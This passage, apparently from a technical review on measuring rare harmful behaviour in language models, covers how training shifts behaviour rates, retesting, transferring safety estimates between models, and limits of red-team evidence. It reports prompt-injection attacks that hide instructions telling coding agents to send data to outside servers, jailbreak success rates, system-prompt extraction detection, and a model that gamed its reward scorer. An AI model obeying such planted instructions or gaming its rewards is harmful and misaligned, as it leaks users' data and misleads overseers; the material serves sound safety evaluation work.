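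Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning on problems that a model solved in fewer than 5 per cent of its attempts, where luck matters most. In GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model had 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer came with sound reasoning. For the trained model, the figure was 23 of 25. On problems from the 2024 AIME, it was 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained model. So lucky guesses don't explain the base models' successes on those sets, though six problems is a small sample. Guessing is less of a concern in programming, since a program that passes a full set of tests is almost never a guess.

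A tester who counts unwanted behaviours can make the same mistake. If the behaviour is approving a forbidden request with a single word, a confused model will sometimes do it by accident, and the tester can only tell by reading the full output.

### Training that did add solutions

Two studies from 2026 found the opposite pattern. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write formal specifications, which state precisely what a program must do, in a language for machine-checked proofs. They fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on worked examples and then applied reinforcement learning. They tested both versions on 300 problems, with up to 256 samples per problem. The final model solved 33 problems that the fine-tuned model never solved, and failed on only one that the fine-tuned model did solve. With just eight samples per problem, the final model solved 88.2 per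 cent of the problems, more than the 85.7 per cent that the fine-tuned model solved with 256.

None of the 33 has been proved unreachable for the fine-tuned model, because zero successes in 256 attempts are still consistent with a success probability of 0.012. Yang's resampling shows how many exclusive wins can disappear with eight times as many samples, so drawing 2,048 samples for each of the 33 would be a fair test. Even so, a ratio of 33 to 1 is very different from the 48 to 175 for ProRL v2. Wang and colleagues also gave the model more feedback than whether an output was right or wrong. They gave partial credit for partly correct outputs, and in 40 per cent of each batch the model had to repair its own failed attempts with the error messages in view.

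*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the narrowing to the training objective. Standard methods average over all the attempts at a problem. MaxRL, the paper's method, averages over only the successful ones, so when one attempt in 16 succeeds, that success counts 16 times as much. Hard problems therefore keep their influence on training. Models trained with MaxRL beat their base models on pass@k in seven of eight settings, which covered two model sizes (1.7 and 4 billion parameters) and four maths benchmarks. Models trained with GRPO, a widely used method, fell behind their base models at large $k$, as Yue and colleagues had found.

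The disagreement is therefore mostly about particular training methods. The methods that most developers had released by 2025 mainly made models more reliable at producing solutions the base model could already reach, and made them lose a few others. Reinforcement learning does not guarantee that the next method will have the same effect, so a tester cannot assume that a trained version will do only what the base model did in testing.

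### "Never sampled" and "cannot be sampled"

Qu points out that finite sampling cannot distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. This matters for later versions because training acts on the model's sampled outputs, and it usually draws far more of them than a test does. The larger runs in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* used 256 prompts per step, 16 attempts per prompt and 1,000 steps, or about 4.1 million outputs. A behaviour with a population rate of one in a million on those prompts would turn up about four times in such a run, but a test of 3,000 outputs would almost certainly miss it. If the reward happens to favour the behaviour, training then starts to make it more common.

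Yang ran into a small case of this in an experiment that rewarded a model for describing the physical set-up of a problem. The model learned to game the scoring program, so Yang could not measure whether the reward had helped.

If a behaviour never appears during training, ordinary reinforcement learning cannot reinforce it. Qu studied this with three small models on synthetic tasks that combine simple operations. Models that could perform every operation reliably still failed to improve when complete solutions never appeared in training. After a modest amount of supervised training on combinations, the models occasionally produced complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then led to large gains. Neither step needs to look alarming on its own, because the supervised training leaves the behaviour rare and reinforcement learning without it would have had no effect.

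### Behaviours that fine-tuning brings out

Supervised fine-tuning does not depend on what the model samples, because the trainer supplies the outputs. It raises the logarithm of the probability $p$ of a correct output, and as *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* notes,

$$\nabla\log p=\frac1p\,\nabla p$$

Each example has a stronger effect when its output is rarer. An output with probability one in a million gets a million times the weight that ordinary reinforcement learning gives it on average. The total change need not be large. By the inequality above, raising a behaviour's probability from one in a million to one in two takes a divergence of at least 6.2 nats, or an average of 0.012 nats per token over a 500-token reply.

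In a study by Wang and colleagues, a 9-billion-parameter model wrote an acceptable specification in 0.2 per cent of attempts. Fine-tuning raised this to 10.1 per cent and reinforcement learning to 58.6 per cent. A tester taking ten samples per problem from the original model would have seen almost no acceptable specifications. But the fine-tuning used about 19,500 examples, so the model may have learned much of this skill during training rather than having it already.

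If the model already had the skill before fine-tuning, anyone with access to the weights can bring it out with little effort, and a tester can learn little about the risk from a null result on the unmodified model. If the fine-tuning examples taught the skill, they are as much a source of the danger as the model is. To find out which happened, a tester can fine-tune the model on a few dozen examples that show the form of an answer but contain none of the knowledge in question, then test it on different questions. The tester should do the same with a second model known to lack the knowledge, as a control.

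The test needs to include questions the model was not trained on. When Yang repeatedly trained a model on 60 hard physics problems, its success rate on them rose from 0.10 to 0.28, but its success rate on the other 293 hard problems did not change. Scoring only the 60 would have made the improvement look general.

### Whether safety training survives later training

Safety training mostly makes harmful outputs improbable rather than impossible, and the less safe variants used as proposal models still produce them often. Refusals therefore persist only as long as later training leaves the probability of harmful outputs low, which the bounds above do not guarantee.

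Later training disturbs behaviours it does not target. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on specifications, scores fell on all four of their general tests, which covered maths, science and programming. Reinforcement learning then recovered about half or more of each loss. None of those tests measured refusals, but training on specification-writing does nothing to preserve refusals either. Williams and colleagues also found that some misbehaviour rates rose and others fell between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, although OpenAI had trained both models for safety.

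Rates can also rise and fall within one training run. In *AUXSPEC*, the share of the 27-billion-parameter model's correct programs that were slow rose to 67.4 per cent during reinforcement learning, then fell to 0.4 per cent by the end. Wu and colleagues found that, on two benchmarks, models could solve more problems at intermediate checkpoints than at the start of training, but fewer by the end. A safety estimate made halfway through a run may therefore be too high or too low for the released model.

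### When to retest

A spot check is a small test for a large change. It makes sense when the old estimate is based on actual hits and there is reason to expect the behaviour has stayed about the same.

| Change since the estimate | What to do |
|---|---|
| Different hardware or server software, same weights | Spot check for a tenfold rise |
| Quantization | Spot check for a doubling |
| A later checkpoint that the developer will not release | Spot check for a tenfold rise |
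| Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on any subject, before release | Full new estimate |
| A looser truncation setting or a longer length limit | Full new estimate |
| Any change, when the old result was zero hits | Full new test |

The last row follows from how the limit is calculated when a test finds no hits. Suppose the old version produced no hits in 3,000 outputs, which gave an upper limit of 0.001. If a spot check of the new version finds none in 300, its limit is 0.01. The old samples can't lower that limit unless the tester can prove a bound $R$ between the versions. Without such a bound, reaching 0.001 again takes 3,000 outputs from the new version with no hits.

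To check whether a behaviour with measured rate $p$ has become more common in another version of the model, the tester draws one output from each of $n$ freshly drawn prompts and raises an alarm if the number of outputs showing the behaviour reaches a set level. With $n=17/p$ and an alarm at 25 such outputs, the check detects a doubling of the rate 95 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm 4 per cent of the time. With $n=0.63/p$ and an alarm at three, it detects a tenfold rise 95 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm 3 per cent of the time.

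| Old rate | Outputs to catch a doubling | Outputs to catch a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,700 | 63 |
| 0.001 | 17,000 | 630 |
| 0.0001 | 170,000 | 6,300 |

A full estimate to within a fifth takes about $100/p$ outputs. The check for a doubling takes about a sixth as many, and the check for a tenfold rise takes less than a hundredth as many. If the old rate is uncertain, the tester should calculate the alarm level from both ends of its interval. After an alarm, the tester makes a full estimate from new samples, because the samples that set off the alarm are biased towards high counts.

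A tester with access to both versions' model weights can first run a check that needs no new outputs. The check uses importance sampling, with the old version as the proposal model. The tester weights each stored hit by its probability under the new version divided by its probability under the old one.

Suppose the old test found 100 hits in 100,000 outputs and the new version gives those 100 outputs four times their old probability on average. The estimated rate rises from 0.001 to 0.004, so the tester can start a full estimate at once. If the average ratio is close to 1, the tester still needs the spot check, because the new version may show the behaviour in words that the old one almost never used.

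## Carrying an estimate over to a different model

Two versions of one model usually start from the same weights, so a tester can compare them and put a bound on how far a rate has moved. A different model may share only some training data with the tested one, and its rates can differ greatly. In the 10,000-sample tests by Angell and colleagues, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer ranged from 17.9 to 99.5 per cent across five models, so the lowest figure would not have been a usable estimate for the model with the highest, or vice versa.

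A tester can borrow other things from an earlier test besides the rate, and each needs its own evidence.

| What might carry over | What the tester would gain | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The set of behaviours | A list of what to look for | The new model shows the listed behaviours, and few others, in a similar number of samples |
| The ranking of prompts by risk | A choice of prompts to sample first | The ranking predicts the risky prompts on models left out of the analysis |
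| The rate | An estimate without any sampling | Predicted rates match measured rates on models left out of the analysis |
| The shape of the tail | A forecast for deployment from a small test | Lines fitted on many models have similar slopes |
| The estimating tool | A ready-made judge, detector or proposal model | The tool's error rates on the new model, checked against human labels |

The evidence is against carrying over a rate to a different model. There is little direct evidence on whether the shape of the tail carries over. Some evidence supports carrying over the set of behaviours and the ranking of prompts, mostly for common behaviours and related models.

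### The same behaviours at different rates

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a search of a booking system. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, studied the order of these calls. Their data included runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same customer-service tasks. They turned a set of runs into an automaton, a diagram with one state for each kind of action and an arrow wherever one action followed another.

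An automaton built from all four models' runs could follow every step that each model took. This is weak evidence for Cho and colleagues' claim that the tools and tasks shape an agent's behaviour more than the model does, because the construction keeps nearly every transition in the runs and so is almost certain to fit all four models. A better test is to build the automaton from one model's runs and replay another's. On average, the automaton could follow 96.2 per cent of the steps in airline tasks, 97.2 per cent in retail and 99.0 per cent in telecoms. The models therefore took mostly the same steps, though with different probabilities.

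This agreement is easier to reach than it sounds, because all four models had the same tools and the automaton tracks only the last action. The automaton also leaves out the contents of each call, so a refund to the right customer looks the same as a refund to a stranger. The 1 to 4 per cent of steps that the automaton could not follow may matter most for rare failures, because in those steps one model did something that another never did in its recorded runs.

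Models that share a weakness can still differ several-fold in how often they show it. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) analysed 630 runs in which a coding agent received a developer task that ended with a hidden instruction to send data to an outside server. Each attack was run 30 times on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 90 times on each of the other models. The table shows how often the agent actually used the network, with a judge model's verdict in brackets.

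| Attack | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive load | 0% (judge: 100%) | 0% (judge: 73%) | 0% (judge: 96%) |
| Split action | 30% (judge: 0%) | 92% (judge: 77%) | 98% (judge: 96%) |
| Both combined | 13% (judge: 0%) | 70% (judge: 66%) | 58% (judge: 81%) |

When success is measured by actual network use, the three attacks rank in the same order for every model. A tester who had measured only GPT-5.4 would have known to try the split-action attack first on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but would have predicted a success rate three times the actual one.

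### Whether models share a ranking of prompts

A simple formula shows what a fully shared ranking would mean. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that model $j$ shows the behaviour on prompt $i$. The Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, assumes that

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\theta_j-b_i$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's overall tendency and $b_i$ is the prompt's resistance. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, fitted this formula to the results of 32 models to measure the difficulty of programming, maths and logic problems.

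If the formula held for unwanted behaviours, a tester would have to measure only one number, $\theta$, on a new model. Suppose two prompts produce the behaviour with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.00001 on the old model, and the first prompt produces it with probability 0.01 on the new model. The formula then gives a probability of 0.0001 for the second prompt on the new model, without any sampling from that prompt.

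A single ranking of models by risk is at best approximate. According to the formula, the model with the higher $\theta$ is riskier on every prompt, so the order of two models could never change. But Llama-3.1-8B overtook Qwen2.5-7B when Angell and colleagues drew more samples, and Mistral-7B went from the riskiest of Kapoor and colleagues' models on plain requests to below both Qwen models under jailbreaks.

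Saban tested how well such a ranking predicts the failures of a model left out of the analysis. The data were pass-or-fail results for 18 models on 2,664 questions from six public tests, which covered maths, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. Saban kept the 1,253 questions that at least one of four leading models failed, and a program sorted them into 25 clusters, mainly by which models had failed them. For each model in turn, Saban rebuilt the clusters without its results and predicted in which clusters it would fail more than half the questions.

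The score is the AUC, the chance that a cluster the model does fail ranks above one it does not. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the averages over the 17 models that Saban could evaluate:

| Basis of the prediction | AUC |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of the other models | 0.74 |
| The five most similar models | 0.84 |
| The single most similar model | 0.88 |

The AUC for individual models ranged from 0.51 for Yi-34B, which is no better than guessing, to 1.00 for GPT-4o-mini. Saban attributes the low scores among older open models to sparse data, since they had results for only three of the six tests. But some held-out models also had relatives in the analysis. GPT-5.4-nano remained when Saban held out GPT-5.4, and Claude Haiku remained when Saban held out Claude Sonnet, while Yi-34B had no relative. The averages therefore better reflect prediction accuracy for a new model from a known family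 than for one from a new family.

Part of the agreement may come from the scoring. Saban ran six models directly and took the results of the other twelve from a public leaderboard. The predictions were nearly perfect for the six, with AUCs of 0.947 to 1.000. On a cluster of questions about business governance, GPT-5.4 failed 96 per cent and Claude Sonnet 100 per cent, while the much older Llama-3 70B failed 7 per cent. A fault in how the software parsed the six models' answers would explain this better than ignorance of the subject. It would also make the six models fail the same questions, so each would be easy to predict from the others.

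The study also concerns ordinary mistakes that a model makes more than half the time. It gives no evidence that models share a ranking of prompts for a behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000.

Even an approximate ranking can save work. With 50 questions spread over the clusters, Saban recovered the order of a new model's weak areas with a Kendall correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.34 for 50 questions picked at random. If there are no ties, about 90 per cent of pairs were in the right order with the clusters and 67 per cent with random picking. At 100 questions, the clusters no longer had an advantage, with a correlation of 0.74 compared with 0.76 for a sample spread over the six original tests.

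A tester can rank prompts by how risky they were on older models and take more samples from the riskiest ones. If the tester weights the hits to correct for the uneven sampling, as in importance sampling, a wrong ranking makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as every prompt has some chance of being selected.

### Borrowing the shape of the tail

Borrowing the tail means testing the new model on a small set of prompts and extrapolating from the results with a slope fitted on another model. In the worked example of a forecast to deployment scale, the slope was −3.60. One prompt in 1,000 reached a probability of 0.019, and extrapolating with that slope gave a forecast that one in 520,000 would exceed 0.5.

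Suppose a new model also reaches 0.019 at one prompt in 1,000. The small test gives this same result whether the model's slope equals the borrowed one, −5 or −2.5. If the slope is −5, the true share of prompts above 0.5 is one in 5.9 million, and the borrowed slope overestimates it by a factor of 11. If the slope is −2.5, the true share is one in 77,000, and the borrowed slope underestimates it by a factor of about seven.

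Jones and colleagues fit the line to test results from the model being predicted, so their reported accuracy is not evidence that a line fitted to one model works for another. The slope depends on how a model's per-prompt probabilities are spread, and Llama-3.1-8B overtaking Qwen2.5-7B suggests that this spread differs between models. Fitting a new line takes only the new model's ten highest scores, so there is little reason to reuse another model's line.

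### When attack success rates are comparable

Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its faults, usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which a judge counts the attack as successful. Readers use these rates to rank models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that such a ranking is meaningful only if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and each rate validly measures its quantity.

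Success rates are often not comparable because they come from different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study by Huang and colleagues in which a new attack on Llama 2 13B succeeded on 89 per cent of requests, compared with 31 per cent for an older attack. The study sampled one output per request for the older attack and 392 for the new one, with eight outputs at each of 49 decoding settings. With 392 outputs, a request with a 1 per cent chance of success per output would succeed at least once 98 per cent of the time.

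Repeating a plain request can be nearly as effective as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at temperature 2, and 83 per cent of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88 per cent on the same model, though with a different judge.

The same trap applies to comparisons between models, so their rates are comparable only at the same number of attempts.

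Attack prompts developed against one model and sent unchanged to another give the second model an advantage. A lower attack success rate on the second model then shows only that it resists attacks designed for a different model. A fair comparison either uses prompts developed on neither model or puts equal effort into attacking each.

The requests can also be invalid. One collection of supposedly harmful prompts included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues also found that answering only one of its ten prompts on political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy. With such prompts, a model that answers harmless questions gets a worse safety score than one that refuses them.

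A judge can distort the comparison even if it is equally accurate on both models. Suppose two models each give harmful answers half the time:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Harmful answers the judge catches | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless answers the judge wrongly flags | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Measured rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The accuracies and measured rates come from an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, and the other percentages follow from them. Model B looks worse only because the judge makes different mistakes on its answers. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a study in which this happened. Two judges often mistook a safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

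The coding-agent attacks show how large such errors can be. In the cognitive-load runs, the judge counted an attack as successful when the agent only described the malicious script or wrote it out as a dry run. In the split-action runs, the judge flagged none of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 30 runs, although the agent used the network in nine of them. Even if a judge works well on one model, people therefore have to check it on every other model by labelling some of that model's outputs, including some that the judge passed as harmless.

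### Detectors, internal signals and proposal models

A detector predicts from a model's behaviour or internal state whether something is going wrong. Cho and colleagues trained detectors to recognise failed customer-service runs by one model, then tested them on runs by the other three models. The AUC is the chance that a detector gives a failed run a higher score than a successful one.

| Tasks | Average AUC on the same model | Average AUC on another model | Range on other models |
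|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.926 | 0.773 | 0.56–0.92 |
| Retail | 0.749 | 0.681 | 0.54–0.79 |
| Telecoms | 0.956 | 0.905 | 0.82–0.99 |

The strongest pairing was a detector trained on GPT-4.1 and used on o4-mini, both from OpenAI. The weakest pairing on airline and retail tasks was a detector trained on o4-mini and used on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from Anthropic. These results are consistent with detectors transferring better within a model family than outside it. But the study included only one model from outside OpenAI, so it cannot show whether the difference comes from the developer or from that particular model.

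A method for building detectors can work on many models even if no single trained detector does. In *The Model's Tell*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) detect attempts to extract confidential text from a model's context. They append a fixed sentence, such as a promise to reveal the system prompt, and record the probability the model assigns to each of its tokens. A small network turns these probabilities into a risk score. The method reached an AUC of at least 0.94 on 11 models, even for unfamiliar attacks. Zhang and colleagues trained a new network for each setting, so a tester using the method on a new model needs labelled examples from that model.

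Signals inside the network are harder to carry over to a different model. The direction that Nazeri and colleagues use to steer their search for harmful text is a list of numbers computed from one model's activations. Another model may need a list of a different length, and even if the lengths match, the same position can mean something else. The tester therefore has to compute a new direction from the new model's activations.

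A signal may also be missing from a closely related model. Gjølbye and colleagues measured how directly a model's activations move from start to end while it writes a solution, corrected for the solution's length. On programming problems, this measure rose with difficulty in all six reasoning models, with a median correlation of 0.41. In related models without reasoning training, the median was −0.04. On logic puzzles, the two groups were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.24. This signal tracked difficulty, not harm, but the results show that an internal measure can depend on both the training and the subject.

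Proposal models are the easiest tools to reuse, because the tester only has to recompute the weights with the new model's probabilities. The new model may give high probability to wordings that the proposal rarely produces, so the tester still needs the checks with plain sampling and a second proposal.

The two models should also have the same tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. If "7291" is one token for one model and two for the other, the tester cannot match their probabilities token by token. A different tokenizer also changes what a "random 40-token prompt" is, as a different surrogate does in RARETRAP.

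### Low rates that come from incapacity

A model can have a low rate of unsafe actions because it chooses well or because it cannot do the task at all. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, separated these cases for agents that operate a phone. They collected 700 moments at which the next action would be either safe or unsafe, such as a payment screen that appears while the agent is downloading a song. An agent could take the safe action, take the unsafe one, or do nothing useful, for example by tapping on an irrelevant part of the screen. These are some of the results on the 684 moments in the main analysis:

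| Model | Success on ordinary tasks | Safe | Unsafe | Nothing useful | Safe share of relevant actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0% | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 88.0% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8% | 15.9% | 34.8% | 49.3% | 31.4% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7% | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 66.7% |

When AutoGLM 9B did something relevant, it was wrong one time in three, compared with about one in eight for Claude Opus 4.6. The two models still look about equally safe if a tester counts only unsafe actions.

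This makes AutoGLM's rate a poor guide to a more capable model. If an improved version failed to do anything useful as rarely as Claude Opus 4.6, but otherwise chose as well as before, its unsafe rate would rise from 9.5 to about 22 per cent. Capability does not predict the rate either, because MobileAgent 3.5 was as successful as Claude on ordinary tasks but took the unsafe action more than four times as often.

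For text models, a tester can check whether a model lacks the ability to do something by giving it harmless tasks that need the same skills. If a model cannot write a working program of any kind, its failure to write a working virus is not evidence about whether it is willing to. The tester should then report how often the model was able to act, and in what share of those cases it acted safely.

### Predicting the rate of an untested model

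Suppose a tester has measured $M$ models and wants to know whether a new one will be worse than all of them. The models are exchangeable if, before any testing, each is as likely as any other to have the highest rate, the second-highest, and so on. The new model then exceeds the worst of the others with probability

$$\frac{1}{M+1}$$

With eight tested models, the chance that a new model will exceed the worst of them is 11 per cent. The tester needs 19 tested models to be 95 per cent sure that a new model will not exceed the worst, since 1/20 is 0.05, and 99 models to be 99 per cent sure. Taking more samples from each model does not reduce these numbers.

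The result does not limit how much worse the new model could be. If the worst of 19 models has a rate of 0.001, the twentieth has up to a 5 per cent chance of a higher rate, and that rate could be 0.002 or 0.5.

An assumption about how the rates are distributed gives an actual range. Because rates can differ by factors of ten, it makes sense to work with their base-10 logarithms, $\log_{10}p$. Suppose eight models have logarithms that average −4, a typical rate of one in 10,000, with a standard deviation of 1, which is a factor of ten. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, the 95 per cent prediction interval for a ninth model is

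$$-4\ \pm\ 2.365\times1\times\sqrt{1+\tfrac18}\ =\ -4\pm2.51$$

The factor 2.365 comes from Student's t-distribution, which accounts for the standard deviation being estimated from only eight values. The interval runs from −6.51 to −1.49, or from about three in ten million to three in a hundred, a span of five orders of magnitude.

A common mistake is to report the interval for the average instead. That interval uses the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt8$ and runs from 0.000015 to 0.0007, which looks far more reassuring. But it describes the typical rate across models, and a new model's rate can easily fall outside it. Testing more models shrinks the interval for the average towards zero width, but the prediction interval stays at least about four orders of magnitude wide because the models' rates differ.

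The results from the eight models give a one-sided 95 per cent upper limit of about 0.01 for the ninth model. Sampling only about 300 outputs from the ninth model and finding no hits gives the same limit, without any assumption about how models resemble each other.

### Why models are not exchangeable

These calculations treat the new model as one more draw from the same population as the others. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) examines what goes wrong when researchers draw conclusions about expensive models from cheaper or publicly available ones. Several of the problems it describes also apply to safety estimates carried over from other models. (The paper also uses the word "exchangeability", but in the causal-inference sense, meaning that the models that received some treatment do not differ systematically from those that did not.)

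Models that share training data or ancestry tend to have similar rates, so eight related models may provide much less information than eight independent ones. If the eight come from only three families and the tester uses family averages with the same standard deviation of 1, the prediction interval spans about ten orders of magnitude instead of five. Families can also be hard to tell apart. Four of the six reasoning models that Gjølbye and colleagues studied were Qwen or Llama models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, so they shared a source of training data despite their different names.

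Averaging across model families hides the differences between them. König and colleagues point out that pooling makes an estimate more precise but can make it less applicable to any one family.

**Newer and more capable models.** The model that needs an estimate is usually the latest one, so it is not a random member of the group. Training data, methods and model size change over time. If a behaviour is becoming more common, the newest model has a much higher chance than $1/(M+1)$ of being the worst. König and colleagues note that experiments on small models cannot show whether their results hold for large ones. A behaviour that appears only above a certain size will be absent from every small model. Saban does not claim that clusters built from older models with 7 to 70 billion parameters would work for models like GPT-5.

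**Selective publication.** König and colleagues cite evidence that some developers test many variants privately and publish the best score. If developers choose which models to release partly by their safety results, published rates of harmful behaviour will be lower than those of a typical unreleased model. The difference matters most for a developer assessing a new model before release, because that model has not yet gone through this selection.

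Random-token prompts are a different test for models with different tokenizers. Weak models may also have low rates of a behaviour only because they can't carry it out, so estimates from a group of weak models could be misleading about a stronger one.

### A study that could test transfer

To find out how well estimates carry over to other models, researchers would need to treat each model, rather than each prompt or output, as one data point, because even a million outputs from one new model give only one result about transfer.

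1. Choose one behaviour. Fix the prompts, the number of attempts, the decoding rule, the length limit and the judge for every model.
2. Group the models into families by developer, shared base model and shared teacher. Set aside whole families, including some that are newer and more capable than the rest.
3. Measure the remaining families. Record each model's rate, its ranking of the prompts, the slope of its tail, and how often it could perform the task at all.
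4. Register predictions for the families set aside, with intervals, before anyone samples from them. Include a simple baseline, such as the average logarithm of the measured rates.
5. Test those families. Have people label some outputs from every model, so that differences in the judge's mistakes do not look like differences between models.
6. Score each of the five things separately. A detector that works on a new family says nothing about whether its rate was predictable.

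For the rate, the error should be the difference between the logarithms:

$$\left|\log_{10}p_{\text{predicted}}-\log_{10}p_{\text{measured}}\right|$$

If the prediction is one in 10,000, measured rates of one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 both have an error of 1 in base-10 logarithms. Without logarithms, the errors would be 0.0009 and 0.00009, and the models with the highest rates would dominate the score. A model with no hits has a measured rate of zero, which has no logarithm, so the researchers should either draw more samples or report whether the upper limit on its rate is consistent with the prediction.

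Such a study needs many models but not many hits from each. Ten hits give an estimate of a model's rate with a standard error of about 0.14 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, which is small compared with a standard deviation of 1 between models. Once every model has about ten hits, the rest of the budget is better used to test more model families.

The number of families also limits what the study can show about its intervals. If the 95 per cent intervals are correct, two or more misses among eight held-out families will happen about 6 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that the intervals cover at least 95 per cent of new families, the researchers would need 59 held-out families without a single miss, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Finding that many separate families would be difficult because models with different names can share a base model or a teacher.

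## Writing a safety claim from tests of one system

A developer who runs 520 harmful prompts and gets no harmful output can truthfully report that result, but readers usually want to know something broader, such as whether the model is safe to release. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a July 2026 preprint by Bandana Kaur of the research group at the company APIsec, calculates how far such a result supports a broader claim.

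Kaur requires that the test use enough independent samples, that its prompts represent those in deployment, and that the result hold for wordings and attacks the test left out. The calculations address only the number of samples.

### How far a clean result should change a belief

Suppose a model's harm rate is either $p$, which would be too risky, or a smaller rate $rp$, which would be acceptable. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ prompts at the risky rate, divided by the same chance at the acceptable rate:

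$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^{n}$$

Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is risky by $\Lambda_0$ gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence at all. Kaur mostly uses $r=0.5$, so the acceptable rate is half the risky one. For 520 prompts, the size of a public set of harmful requests called AdvBench, a clean result has these effects on someone who started at even odds:

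| Risky rate | Acceptable rate | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the model is risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 0.073 | falls from 50% to 6.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.77 | falls from 50% to 43.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.97 | falls from 50% to 49.3% |

The same clean result is strong evidence about a 1 per cent rate and almost none about a rate of one in 10,000.

Kaur's term "evidential ceiling" means the largest factor by which one result can change the odds within a given testing budget. If the budget allows at most $N$ prompts and the tester requires a likelihood ratio of $\tau$ or less, a clean result can meet that standard only for risky rates above

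$$p_{\min}\approx\frac{-\ln\tau}{N(1-r)}$$

Testing with 100,000 prompts can halve the odds ($\tau=0.5$) only for rates above about 1.4 in 100,000, and cut them to a tenth only for rates above 4.6 in 100,000.

### The ladder of claims

Kaur turns the formula into a table of claims, with the number of clean, independent prompts that each one requires:

| Claim | Rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
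|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm rate has an upper limit at 95% confidence | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| The odds of the risky rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds fall to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds fall to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

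The top row is easy to misread because the upper limit may be far above the rate in the column heading. For 520 clean prompts, the upper limit is 0.57 per cent, or about one in 174.

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. A clean run on it supports every claim in the table for a rate of 1 in 100, but only the first two for a rate of 1 in 1,000.

How far the odds have to fall depends on how much worse it is to release a risky model than to delay an acceptable one. If it is $L$ times as bad, and the odds of the model being risky were $O_0$ before the test, release is the better choice when $\Lambda_0\le 1/(L\,O_0)$. With $L=100$ and even odds, $\Lambda_0$ must be at most 0.01, which requires the bottom row. If earlier evidence had already put the odds at one to ten, the limit would be 0.1 and the fourth row would be enough.

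### Related prompts and chosen hypotheses

The table assumes independent prompts, but test sets often contain families of prompts made from one template. By the earlier correction for correlated samples, 520 prompts in families of ten with a within-family correlation of 0.1 are worth about 274 independent ones. The clean result then cuts the odds of a 1 per cent rate by a factor of 4 instead of 14. With families of 25, the factor is about 2. (Putting an effective number into the formula is an approximation, as Kaur acknowledges, and recommends a model of the correlation itself.)

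A more serious problem is that the likelihood ratio compares only two rates, and the tester chooses both. These are the effects of 520 independent prompts on the odds of a 1 per cent rate for three choices of the acceptable rate:

| Acceptable rate | No harmful outputs | One harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | odds fall by a factor of 1.7 | odds fall by a factor of 1.5 |
| 0.5% | odds fall by a factor of 14 | odds fall by a factor of 7 |
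| 1 in a million | odds fall by a factor of 186 | odds rise by a factor of 54 |

In the middle row, a single harmful output is evidence that the model has the acceptable rate rather than the risky one. At the risky rate, we would expect about five harmful outputs in 520, and at the acceptable rate between two and three. A clean result would also favour the acceptable rate, whereas Kaur's abstract describes a clean result at such rates as "outweighing a single reproduced failure". For someone who accepts only a rate of one in a million, the same harmful output is strong evidence of danger.

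The boundary also depends on this choice, and falls from 1.4 to 0.7 in 100,000 if the acceptable rate is close to zero. A report should therefore start with the count and the upper limit, which do not depend on a choice of hypotheses, and should state any likelihood ratio together with the two rates it compares.

### Attacks that tell safe models from unsafe ones

A natural objection is that skilled red-teamers do not just run through a fixed list of prompts. Kaur replies that the same formula covers them, with different rates. Let $q_1$ be the chance that an attack campaign draws out the behaviour from a risky model, and $q_0$ the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. If $n$ independent campaigns all fail, the likelihood ratio is

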